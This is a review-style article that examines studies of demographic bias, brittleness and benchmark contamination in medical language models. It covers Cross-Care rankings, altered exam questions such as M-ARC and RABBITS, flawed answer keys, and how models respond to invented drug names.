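With only two genders, tau for a single disease can only be 1 or −1, so the useful figure is the average across the 15 diseases. In the survey, men have the higher rate for nine of them, so a model that always ranks men first scores 0.20, and one that always ranks women first scores −0.20. Many of the models' published gender scores are exactly 0.20 or −0.20, often because the model ranked the same gender first almost every time. The Pile's counts score higher, at 0.47, because they match the survey for 11 diseases.

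### Models trained only on The Pile

Pythia and Mamba are two families of open base models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their developers trained them on The Pile, the same text that Chen and colleagues counted.

Agreement between the models and the survey was near zero for both race and gender, regardless of model size. The models usually agreed more with the counts from the text, especially for gender, but were still far from matching them. In the text, White was the most-mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases. In the models, the top group was usually either White or Black, and it often differed from the top group in the text. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both. The second-to-last group was Hispanic for almost every disease in the models, but Indigenous for 86 diseases in the text.

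On gender, larger models generally followed the text less closely, and the match was no better for diseases the text mentions often than for those it mentions rarely. If the models were simply copying, larger models and frequently mentioned diseases should have shown a closer match.

According to the introduction, differences in the pretraining data "align with these logits, irrespective of model size and architecture", but the results section describes the agreement on the top racial group as "generally poor". Both can be true, because tau depends on the whole order. Suppose the text ranks the groups White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Indigenous, Pacific Islander, and a model ranks them Black, White, Asian, Indigenous, Hispanic, Pacific Islander. Only two of the 15 pairs are reversed and tau is 0.73, but the model's top group differs from the text's. The study found a loose resemblance between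 the models and their training text, which is poor support for the claim that models reproduce the associations in a corpus.

### What alignment and medical training changed

Chen and colleagues also tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, whose developers have not published the pretraining text. Across all the versions and languages, tau against the survey ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. No model agreed with the survey on gender as well as The Pile's raw counts did.

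The most informative comparison is between the base version of Llama 2 70B and four models built on it: Tulu 2, which had supervised fine-tuning; a version of Tulu 2 with DPO; Meta's chat version, which had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); and Meditron, which had continued pretraining on medical text. These are the results in English:

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Diseases with Black first | Diseases with White first | Race: tau with base model | Race: tau with survey | Gender: tau with survey |
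|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 19 | – | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65 | 24 | 0.98 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| DPO | 54 | 34 | 0.98 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| RLHF chat | 86 | 3 | 0.91 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Medical (Meditron) | 60 | 29 | 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO left the racial rankings almost unchanged. A tau of 0.98 means that about one pair in 100 changed order. The chat version's and Meditron's rankings changed more, but still in fewer than one pair in 20, and neither came meaningfully closer to the survey. In French, their rankings changed more and in opposite directions. The chat version's tau with the survey rose from 0.02 to 0.22, while Meditron's fell to −0.13.

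A high average tau can hide a large change at the top of the ranking. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral 7B raised the number of diseases for which the model ranked White first from 38 to 87, yet the average tau between its rankings and the base model's was 0.92. Swapping the top two of six groups reverses only one of the 15 pairs, but it changes the model's first choice, which may be all a user sees.

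The paper's text and tables do not always agree. According to the text, every alignment method reduced Llama 2's preference for the Black group in English, but the tables show that the chat version raised it from 70 diseases to 86. The text also states that no method made the base model more accurate. That is true for race in English but not for gender, where the base model's order of men and women matched the survey for three of the 15 diseases and the chat version's matched it for ten.

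This improvement is unlikely to reflect medical knowledge. In Chinese, matches fell from eight to three with the same chat version, which put non-binary patients first for 88 of the 89 diseases. A rule that always put men first would get nine matches in any language.

### The same diseases in four languages

GPT-4 translated the templates into Spanish, French and Chinese, and native speakers corrected them. The base models' racial rankings depended heavily on the language. The table gives the group that each model most often put first, with the number of diseases out of 89:

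| Base model | English | Spanish | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Black (70) | Black (89) | White (89) | White (89) |
| Mistral 7B | Black (51) | Black (51) | White (89) | White (88) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Asian (78) | Black (52) | Black (89) | Asian (89) |
| Llama 3 70B | Asian (89) | Black (86) | Black (89) | White (61) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment methods "minimally resolve" these inconsistencies. They say they have no good explanation for them, but suggest that the mixture of pretraining text affects a model's associations more than alignment does, because alignment mostly changed a model's choices in the language of its preference data. They add that further pretraining on medical text might not solve the problem.

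Their own figures support the premise for Mistral but not for Llama 2. After developers tuned Mistral on English data, its gender rankings had a tau with the base model's of about 0.85 in English and at least 0.95 in the other three languages. Llama 2's gender rankings changed more in Chinese (a tau of 0.67 after supervised fine-tuning) than in English (0.85). Even if the pattern were consistent, it would take cross-tuning experiments to show that pretraining was the cause.

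Grammar may explain some of the gender results. Seven of the ten Spanish templates use the masculine "los pacientes", and no model put women first for any disease in Spanish. The French templates use the masculine "les patients", and Mistral, Qwen and Llama 3 put men first for all 89 diseases in French. But Llama 2's French rankings put women first, so grammar cannot be the whole explanation.

The survey is also a questionable standard for other languages. The published templates do not name a country, and nothing in a Chinese sentence about who usually has diabetes suggests that it concerns Americans. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) used a more suitable standard, comparing patient cases written by three Chinese models with China's national statistics. In one model's cases, 79.2% of hypertension patients were male, compared with 42.4% nationally.

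### What the rankings measure

The biggest problem with Cross-Care is that many of the rankings hardly depend on the disease. In the published comparison for the 15 survey diseases, Llama 3 70B always ranked Asian patients first, Hispanic patients last and women ahead of men, although Asian Americans have the lowest rate of the five groups for 11 of those diseases. If a model had learned anything about who gets which disease, even something false, its order should vary between diseases. A constant order suggests that the score mostly reflects how well the group's name fits the sentence.

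Researchers could check whether a model's scores favor one group's name regardless of disease by scoring the same sentences with a neutral phrase such as "this illness" in place of the disease, then subtracting those scores from the originals. Chen and colleagues ranked the raw averages instead. The ten templates gave similar racial rankings, with an average tau between templates of 0.41 to 0.92, depending on the model. This agreement doesn't rule out a general tendency to favor one group's name, because that would also carry over from template to template.

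If the rankings mainly reflect preferences for certain words, a tau of 0.98 shows that alignment fine-tuning preserved those preferences, but it provides little evidence about what fine-tuning did to medical associations.

Logits are meaningful only relative to the other logits at the same point in the text, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The logits for "Black" and "White" after "arthritis patients are usually" can be compared, since the preceding words are identical. In four of the ten templates, however, the group comes before the disease. Any logits for the disease's name then follow different words for each group, and part of the difference between them may be arbitrary. Log-probabilities would avoid this problem.

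The example in the paper's main text, "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", also doesn't match the survey, because it is about each group's share of patients, while the survey gives rates within each group. This matters little for the models' scores, because only one template in the published list takes that form and most of the others are about rates.

The choice between disease rates and shares of patients matters much more for the text counts. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, lists each group's share of the US population. Multiplying these shares by the survey's rates gives a rough estimate of how patients are divided among the groups. About 50% of diabetes patients are White, 25% Hispanic, 16% Black, 7% Asian and under 2% Indigenous, although the Indigenous rate is the highest and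 the White rate the lowest. The Pile's ranking of the groups for diabetes has a tau of −0.8 with the rates and 0.6 with the shares of patients. Over all 15 diseases, the average tau is about −0.05 with the rates and 0.68 with the shares.

The Pile's counts resemble one real statistic mostly because of the sizes of the groups, so the resemblance is not evidence of medical detail. White Americans are the largest group in the population, among patients and in the text, and Indigenous Americans are the smallest of the five groups in the population and nearly always in the text.

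Finally, some of the counted words have other meanings. "White", for example, also appears in "white blood cells", a common phrase in medical text. Chen and colleagues tried software that distinguishes these uses, but it was too slow to run on all of The Pile, so their counts for White and Black include an unknown number of references to colour rather than race. "Hispanic" doesn't have this problem. Writers who mention a patient's race only when the patient is not White cause the opposite error, because the counts then miss White patients. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out.

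### Text counts beside GPT-4's cases

*Seeds of Stereotypes* compared disease associations in text with those in a model's writing, which is closer to how people use models. Hansen and colleagues searched the 1.2 trillion tokens of RedPajama for 18 diseases and counted the race and gender terms within 50 words of each mention. They compared the proportions for four racial groups with estimates for real patients and with patient cases that GPT-4 had written for an earlier audit by Zack and colleagues.

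Only 8.23% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby, while 43.27% had a gender term. Among the racial terms, 45.70% referred to Black people, who make up 12.05% of the US population, and 37.66% to White people, who make up 57.84%.

Cross-Care used a similar method and found that White was mentioned more often than Black with nearly every disease. The two studies used different collections, diseases and keyword lists, and neither could tell whether "white" and "black" referred to a race or a colour. The order of the two most-mentioned groups evidently depends on what text, diseases and keywords a study chooses, which weakens any claim that a model has or has not copied that order.

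For some diseases, GPT-4's cases seemed to exaggerate the skew in the text. The text over-represented Black patients for every disease except hepatitis B, and GPT-4 over-represented them even more, most starkly for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis. The text slightly over-represented Asian patients with hepatitis B, and GPT-4 over-represented them massively. Picking likely tokens can increase a skew in this way.

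Sharpening does not easily explain the results for tuberculosis. It favours whichever group the text already makes most likely, but Hispanic patients were under-represented in the text and over-represented in GPT-4's cases. Hansen and colleagues call their results "mixed" on whether frequency in training data mainly determines a model's output. They suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small amount of text, or may connect a group to a disease through something else, such as poverty. They could not test either idea because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 had also been through alignment, which may have changed the cases it writes.

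They also argue that there is no ideal distribution for the text to match. For instance, if each group were mentioned in proportion to its share of the population, Pacific Islanders would hardly appear in the text.

### Later tests

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) is the later work closest to Cross-Care, but it compares probabilities instead of rankings. It tests whether models accurately represent how common various traits and illnesses are in parts of the US population. Its 169 tasks, built from ten national datasets, include diabetes rates by sex and race.

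They asked each question in two ways. In one, they asked about a person ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?") and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". In the other, they asked the model to choose the probability from a list of ranges. A score of 100 means the model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and a score of zero means they are no better than an uninformed guess.

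With yes-or-no probabilities, the best average scores were 22 for tasks with one characteristic, such as age, and 17 for tasks that combined several. When the researchers asked the models directly for the probability, the best scores rose to 41 and 33. This suggests that models contain more information about rates than their probabilities for other wordings show, and Cross-Care's sentence scores could have missed it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one could ask a model for prevalence rates, but they were more interested in general associations than in recall of facts.

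The scoring is strict when a condition is uncommon. If 10% of every group has a disease, guessing that nobody has it is off by ten percentage points. A model that answers 15% scores 50, and one that answers 20% is just as far off as that guess and scores zero. But the models also did badly compared with a rule that gives everyone the national average. That rule would have scored 46 on the 63 tasks that Plečko and colleagues used to test OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and if it marked the zero point, every model would score close to zero. The models' answers reflected little of how rates differ between groups, which is what Cross-Care was designed to measure.

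Alignment made little difference here either. Instruction-tuned models did as well as their base models or somewhat better, but all the models did poorly. Most models scored slightly lower on tasks that mentioned race or sex, so training that makes models cautious about these subjects may have had a small effect. It cannot explain the poor results overall.

Plečko and colleagues also tried to teach two small models the right frequencies. They sampled people from two of the surveys, had another model write short life stories about them (2,500 per survey), and fine-tuned the small models on the stories. The scores did not improve consistently. On tasks that combined several characteristics, the fine-tuned models showed no gains when asked for the probability outright. This is some evidence against the idea that a model simply absorbs the frequencies in its text. But 2,500 stories is very little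 training data, and dividing them by age, race and income leaves only a handful for each kind of person.

For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine small models from scratch, one for each combination of three architectures and three text collections of equal size. They then tested how readily each model prescribed pain medication to patients of different groups. Models trained on medical literature leaned towards prescribing more medication to Black patients than to patients of unstated ethnicity, while models trained on web text leaned towards prescribing less. Models with different architectures showed different biases even when trained on identical text, so counts from the text alone could not have predicted these differences. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model for each combination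 and none had more than 179 million parameters.

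## Changing familiar exam questions and cases

Researchers who don't have a model's training text can't compare the model with it, but they can change a question the model probably knows and check whether the answer changes as it should. Some changes make no medical difference, such as replacing "ibuprofen" with "Advil". Others reverse the right answer, such as stating that the parents have agreed to a treatment they refuse in the usual version of the case. A model that relies on a familiar pattern instead of the details it is given may change its answer when only the drug's name changes and keep it when the parents agree.

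Most of these studies use two public sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA consists mainly of long patient cases written for the US medical licensing exam. MedMCQA has shorter questions, usually about a single fact, from Indian entrance exams. Changing the patient's race or sex instead of a medical detail can reveal bias.

### Brand names and irrelevant details

*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RABBITS, a test that replaces generic drug names with brand names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians reviewed the altered questions and removed any in which the swap had introduced an error or ambiguity, which left 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, with drops ranging from 1 to 10%. Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger open models at the time, dropped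 from 76.6% to 69.7%. Commercial models generally lost less.

When the researchers asked directly which brand matched which generic drug, the larger models were right more than 97% of the time, but they did not always apply that match when answering clinical questions. This gap also matters when users make false requests about equivalent drugs. It may exist because generic names appear more often in training data. They are more common than brand names in all four text collections that Gallifant and colleagues searched, so a model was probably trained on more text about side effects and interactions that uses the generic name.

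Real conversations and notes also contain much that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, took 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA, removed the answer options and made three altered versions. In the first, they scattered ten sentences about the patient's hobbies, job or home through the case. In the second, they replaced words with clinical abbreviations. For the third, they had a model rewrite the case as a clinician might tell it aloud, with hesitations and different units.

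Across the nine models tested, all with public weights, the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy the most. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, and MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, fell from 35.0% to 28.6%. The two most accurate models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering.

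In one case, a man has kidney failure, fever and purplish mottling of the feet two weeks after doctors placed a stent in a coronary artery. The procedure dislodged cholesterol from an artery wall, and the fragments blocked small vessels in his kidneys and feet. An added sentence mentions that he renovated his kitchen and picked out granite countertops. gpt-oss-120b dismissed the countertops as irrelevant in its chain of thought and gave the right diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed a kidney crisis due to scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, and blamed silica from the granite.

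Silica dust is a real risk factor for scleroderma in people who cut stone, but the model applied that association to a patient who had only chosen a countertop. The added sentence therefore had slightly more medical content than the researchers intended. One clinician reviewed the additions in a tenth of the cases and judged all of them irrelevant, but a check of that size can miss examples like this.

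Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B showed that the content of the sentences caused the drop. When Cai and colleagues replaced all ten sentences with blank spaces of the same length, accuracy stayed at 39.0%. A single irrelevant sentence lowered it to 35.4%.

No model lost as many as four points from abbreviations or rewriting, and some lost none. Even these small losses may overstate the difficulty of real notes, because the software that inserted the abbreviations also made substitutions that clinicians rarely use, such as "sh" for "she".

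### Have the models seen the questions before?

MedQA and MedMCQA have been online for years, so their questions may be in a model's training data. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, for runs of eight tokens from each question. They found matches for 99.21% of MedQA's test questions and 34.13% of MedMCQA's. They suggest that models' scores may come more from memorization than from reasoning, and that this contamination explains why changing drug names lowered scores less on MedQA than on MedMCQA.

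The result is hard to interpret because the drop was larger on MedMCQA, although the models had seen more of MedQA. If they recognised questions by their wording, we would expect a change of wording to do more harm on MedQA. Memory could still explain the result if a long MedQA case remains recognisable after one word changes. But the length of the questions could also explain it, without any memory. In a one-line MedMCQA question, the drug's name may be most of the information, so an unfamiliar name would do more harm.

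OLMo, a model trained on Dolma, gives the most direct evidence, and it weakens the case that models memorized the questions. It scored 31.2% on the MedQA questions both before and after the swap, while guessing among four options would score 25%. This small model had evidently not learned the answers from text that overlapped with nearly every question, and its score had little room to fall. An overlap of eight tokens is also a loose sign of contamination, since the stock phrase "which of the following is the most likely" is eight words long.

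Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for signs of memorization in current models whose training text is secret. They showed twelve models only the four answer options and asked them to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each result matched the original question. The best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a match for about a quarter of the questions.

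On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. The others made up 73% to 91% of all questions, depending on the model, so the memory this test detects can account for only a small part of the scores. Even the seven-point gap may have another cause, because an easy question is easier to answer and its text is easier to guess from the options. The reconstructions that the judge accepted contained, on average, only 18.5% of the original's words, so the models probably inferred many of these questions. The test can also miss memory, since a model might remember an answer without being able to recreate the question.

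The small effect of rewriting in the experiment by Cai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If those models had depended on the exact wording of MedQA, retelling every case in different words should have lowered their scores by far more than four points.

A model can be familiar with a type of question without remembering any particular one. A drop in its score when the questions are changed doesn't show whether that familiarity came from pretraining, from fine-tuning on public question sets, or from reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, which rewards any habit that leads to the right letter. Telling these sources apart would again require testing the base model or retraining.

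### The patient without a brain

In psychology, the "Einstellung effect" is people's tendency to keep using a familiar method when it no longer works. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-ARC, a set of 100 exam questions written to provoke the same error in models. Each question has a familiar cue that points to a wrong answer. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians considered it reasonable for a new medical graduate.

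Some of the questions contain a fact that rules out the usual diagnosis. Others give a value beyond the usual threshold for treatment and explain why the threshold does not apply to the patient. In 53 of the questions, one option is to gather more information, and the right answer depends on whether the case already provides enough to act on.

One question in Kim and colleagues describes a lethargic 40-year-old man on life support who takes warfarin and aspirin, both of which make bleeding more likely. An invented condition called "Nobrain syndrome" has left him with no brain, eyes or limbs. His EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The options are a CT scan to look for bleeding in the head, an MRI scan to look for a stroke, another EEG, plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin, or a fuller medical history.

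Without the syndrome, this would be a standard emergency. A drowsy patient on two drugs that promote bleeding may have a brain haemorrhage, so the familiar answer is to order a CT scan immediately.

The man's syndrome means he has no brain, so he cannot have a brain haemorrhage or a stroke, and neither scan is useful. His EEG is as expected and does not need repeating. Nothing in the case suggests bleeding elsewhere, so there is no urgent reason to reverse the warfarin. He may have been lethargic for years, so the correct choice is to ask for more history.

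OpenAI's GPT-4o chose plasma and vitamin K. Its explanation was that the lethargy and abnormal EEG might indicate bleeding inside the skull, and that scans could follow once the patient was stable. GPT-4o avoided the CT scan, the most obvious wrong option, but its reasoning still depended on the patient having a brain.

The case is absurd, and Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients, but they say that they want to expose how models fail and that ordinary exams were designed to assess people. This is a fair defence of M-ARC as a stress test, but it also means that a score does not estimate how often a model would be wrong in a clinic.

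The published study tested model versions available in late 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. Models often repeated the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs was a poor sign that an answer was right.

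Two families of medical models, Medalpaca and Meditron, scored close to zero, although guessing would have scored nearly 20%. Their replies went off topic, so the scores probably reflect a failure to follow instructions more than a lack of medical knowledge.

The physicians fell for the traps too. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of them answered incorrectly, perhaps partly because they had two hours for the whole test, or 72 seconds per question. Kim and colleagues checked whether these 20 questions were themselves faulty. They expected faulty questions to produce inconsistent answers, but DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of them and consistently wrong on eight. Ambiguous questions would produce inconsistent answers, but a wrong answer key would make a good model look consistently wrong. The researchers also reread the questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians had missed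 and found no systematic flaws.

Models can make the same mistake with familiar ethics cases. Shelly Soffer and colleagues (2025) altered several for *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, and Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of them work, describes two examples. In a well-known puzzle, a boy and his father are in an accident, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son". The surgeon is his mother. The researchers' version states that the father is the surgeon, yet some models still answered that it was the mother. In the other example, religious parents have agreed to a blood transfusion for their child, but many models still advised overriding the parents as if they had refused.

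Mount Sinai's account gives no error rates, so its examples show that the failure happens but not how often. Pretraining is a plausible cause of the error on the surgeon puzzle, because the puzzle's standard solution appears on many web pages. But alignment that discourages gender stereotypes could also reward a model for saying that the surgeon is a woman.

### Taking away the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's case unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. The researchers gave six models both versions and prompted them to reason step by step.

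| Model | Type | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | General | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on each. But the altered questions are harder, because a model has to reject every specific option, including some that might be a sensible second choice, rather than just recognise the best one listed. The clinician turned down 32 of the 100 altered questions, presumably because another option was still defensible in many of them. People might also lose points on the altered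 version, but the study had no human comparison group.

The harder format does not easily explain the differences between models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, but Gemini lost almost four times as many points when the questions changed. Something other than ability on these questions made it more brittle. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because one question is worth 1.5 points. The published confidence intervals do little to reduce this uncertainty, since their endpoints match fractions of 74 questions instead of 68.

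Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and had a model compare each free-text answer with the answer key. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, remained the most accurate, but its score fell from about 90% to about 66%. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options.

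Some of the questions, however, make no sense without options. One from MedMCQA asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, which could have many correct answers. Questions like this inflate the drop, but they probably don't account for most of it. On MedBullets, a set of patient cases, the four models for which the paper gives separate figures still lost 28 to 35 points.

The two medical models in the study, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most points overall (40.0 and 37.6). Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. The evidence is weak, because MedGemma 4B's loss was about average on MedBullets, and the study did not include the general Gemma models from which Google built MedGemma.

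### When the answer key is wrong

A model can also lose points because a question is flawed. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) took the 63 MedQA questions, out of 1,273, that o1 had answered incorrectly and traced each one to the question bank it came from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, and 12 were ambiguous in ways the question banks had since corrected. Together these make up 41% of o1's apparent errors.

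One ambiguous question describes an infant with a heart murmur and trouble feeding. The answer key gives a missing piece of chromosome 22 as the cause, but the mother's drinking during pregnancy is also a plausible cause. The question bank later added that the infant's muscles spasm during a blood pressure reading, which points to the missing piece of chromosome 22.

Leaving out the 26 faulty questions raises o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%. There may be more faulty questions, because Liu and colleagues checked only those that o1 got wrong. Checking the ones it got right could also help detect memorization, since a model that gives the official answer to a question with a missing figure has either guessed well or seen the answer before.

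Models rarely flag such problems. Neither o1 nor o3-mini flagged a fault in any of the 26 questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 flagged faults in six.

Of the 37 genuine errors that remained, 11 came from giving too much weight to a misleading detail. For example, o1 focused on a man's exposure to asbestos when his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking pointed to lung cancer. Ordinary exam questions evidently contain some of the same traps that researchers build on purpose.

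Nananukul and Kejriwal found similar problems in four question sets. All twelve models disagreed with the answer key on 107 of the 3,076 questions, and at least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. Models trained on much of the same web text can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong. No clinician decided which answers were correct.

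Faulty questions distort a model's score more than they distort the measured effect of altering the questions, because the original and altered versions usually share the same fault. They matter most when scores are high. If a model scores 95%, errors in the exam may account for much of the remaining 5%.

### Reasoning models and newer results

Reasoning models' scores fell less than general models' scores in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, but this advantage was not consistent across the early studies. On the original M-ARC test, DeepSeek-R1 scored only two points higher than DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same company. Size also matters. Qwen3-4B also wrote out its reasoning in the tests by Cai and colleagues, but irrelevant sentences lowered its score by 4.8 points, more than twice the drop for the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

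Later reasoning models did far better on M-ARC. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem et al., 2026) repeated the test, with several of the same researchers as the original study. Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, scored 75%, compared with the physicians' 66%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast also showed no statistically significant difference from the physicians, while models without reasoning still did poorly. The original study's finding that physicians outperform the best models was out of date about two months after a journal published it.

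The improvement shows in individual questions. A strong reasoning model recognised that the patient without a brain could not have a brain haemorrhage. On another question, o1 had recommended measuring a child's blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible, but GPT-5.1 answered correctly. Of the 20 questions that most physicians had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five.

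Some of the gain may come from newer models having trained on the questions, which Kim and colleagues had put online. Even with the gain, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 21 points lower on M-ARC than on unaltered questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, where it scored 96.1% in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. The two exams differ in many ways besides their traps, so the gap is only a rough sign that unusual cases remained harder for the model.

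These are no longer the newest models, and the drops in the RABBITS, Bedi and Cai studies come from even older ones. The 2026 results from Nananukul and Kejriwal show that current models still depend heavily on answer options. They do not show whether those models would still give the familiar answer after a decisive detail has changed.

Shidara and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its highest setting, which allows the longest chain of thought. A model may avoid the familiar answer when it reasons first but still give it when it answers immediately. In that case, reasoning training would have hidden the tendency without removing it, and the error could return if a hospital chose a faster, cheaper setting. Researchers could test for this by giving the same model the same altered questions with reasoning switched off.

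## Testing models with invented drug names

A model can't have read about an invented drug during training, whereas it may have seen an exam question. If it describes the drug anyway, the description has to come from the name or the wording of the prompt. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used invented drugs to find out what models infer from a name alone, then estimated how much of the models' behaviour on 653 real drugs depends on the same inference.

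### Why drug names share endings

The World Health Organization (WHO) has published standard generic names for drugs since 1953. The names of related drugs share a part so that anyone who handles medicines can recognise the group, as WHO's *Guidance on INN* explains. For example, "-cillin" marks antibiotics related to penicillin, and "-ciclib" marks drugs that block enzymes called cyclin-dependent kinases. Most of these parts are endings, but a few come first, such as "cef-" for another family of antibiotics. American names nearly always match the international ones, and the American Medical Association's *United States Adopted Names approved stems* gives the same reason for the shared parts.

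The WHO calls the shared part the "stem". Mo and colleagues use "stem" for the other part, which belongs to a single drug. In their terms, "ampicillin" has the stem "ampi-" and the ending "-cillin".

The endings have very consistent meanings. WHO's *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)* (2013) lists more than 60 names in which "-cillin" has its official meaning and one, xantocillin, in which it does not. As with "-olol", a model can therefore predict much of the text about a "-cillin" drug without having learned about that drug.

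### Real, invented and meaningless names

The first experiment used the American Medical Association's list of 655 standard name parts, each with an example drug and a definition of its class. Mo and colleagues dropped two irregular names and made two variants of each of the others. For ampicillin, one variant kept the real ending but attached it to a made-up stem ("dimicillin"), and the other replaced the ending too ("dimiglimto"). They searched Google for every invented name to make sure that no medicine is sold under it.

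Ten models answered a multiple-choice question and an open question. The multiple-choice question was "What is dimicillin?", and the options were the definition of the "-cillin" class, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open question was whether the drug was effective for a condition that the real drug treats. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each answer treated the drug as real, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.3% of a sample of 300.

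Overall, models chose the class definition, or wrote as if the drug existed, more often for invented names with real drug endings than for meaningless names. For example, they described dimicillin as an antibiotic for bacterial infections. In the multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini models, than in models with about 7 billion parameters.

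The open question gives the model a hint, because it names a disease and implies that the drug exists. Mo and colleagues therefore also asked "What is dimicillin?" without answer options, and attached real drug-name endings to everyday words, as in "tablecillin". Models still tended to describe these as real medicines and make up properties for them.

The paper is inconsistent about how reliable the effect is. The researchers tested each ending with ten made-up stems on two of the models, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The main text reports that few endings worked consistently, while the appendix describes consistent effects as widespread. In both, the strongest endings include those of several families of cancer drugs that each block a particular protein.

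### Splitting a name into its effects

An invented name shows what a model can do with an ending, but not whether it relies on the ending when the drug is real. To test this, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name. In the subscripts below, the first letter refers to the stem and the second to the ending, with R for real and N for made up. The probabilities are invented to illustrate two possible cases.

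| Version | Example | Probability of the right answer, case 1 | Probability of the right answer, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_RR: real stem, real ending | ampicillin | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| p_NR: made-up stem, real ending | dimicillin | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| p_RN: real stem, made-up ending | ampiglimto | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| p_NN: made-up stem, made-up ending | dimiglimto | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the multiple-choice test, p is the probability the model gives to the class definition. In the open test, it is the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only choices. The total signal is the difference that the real name makes compared with a meaningless one:

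Total = p_RR − p_NN

It has three parts:

Ending = p_NR − p_NN

Stem = p_RN − p_NN

Whole name = p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN

The whole-name part is what the correct combination adds beyond the separate effects of the stem and the ending. The three parts sum to the total, p_RR − p_NN, because the p_NR and p_RN terms cancel and one −p_NN remains.

In case 1, the total is 0.80. The ending contributes 0.60, the stem 0.10 and the whole name 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.10. Dividing by the total gives scores of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the ending accounts for most of the total. In case 2, the total is the same, but the ending contributes 0.10, the stem 0.05 and the whole name 0.65. The whole-name score is about 0.81 because the model responds almost entirely to the full name "ampicillin".

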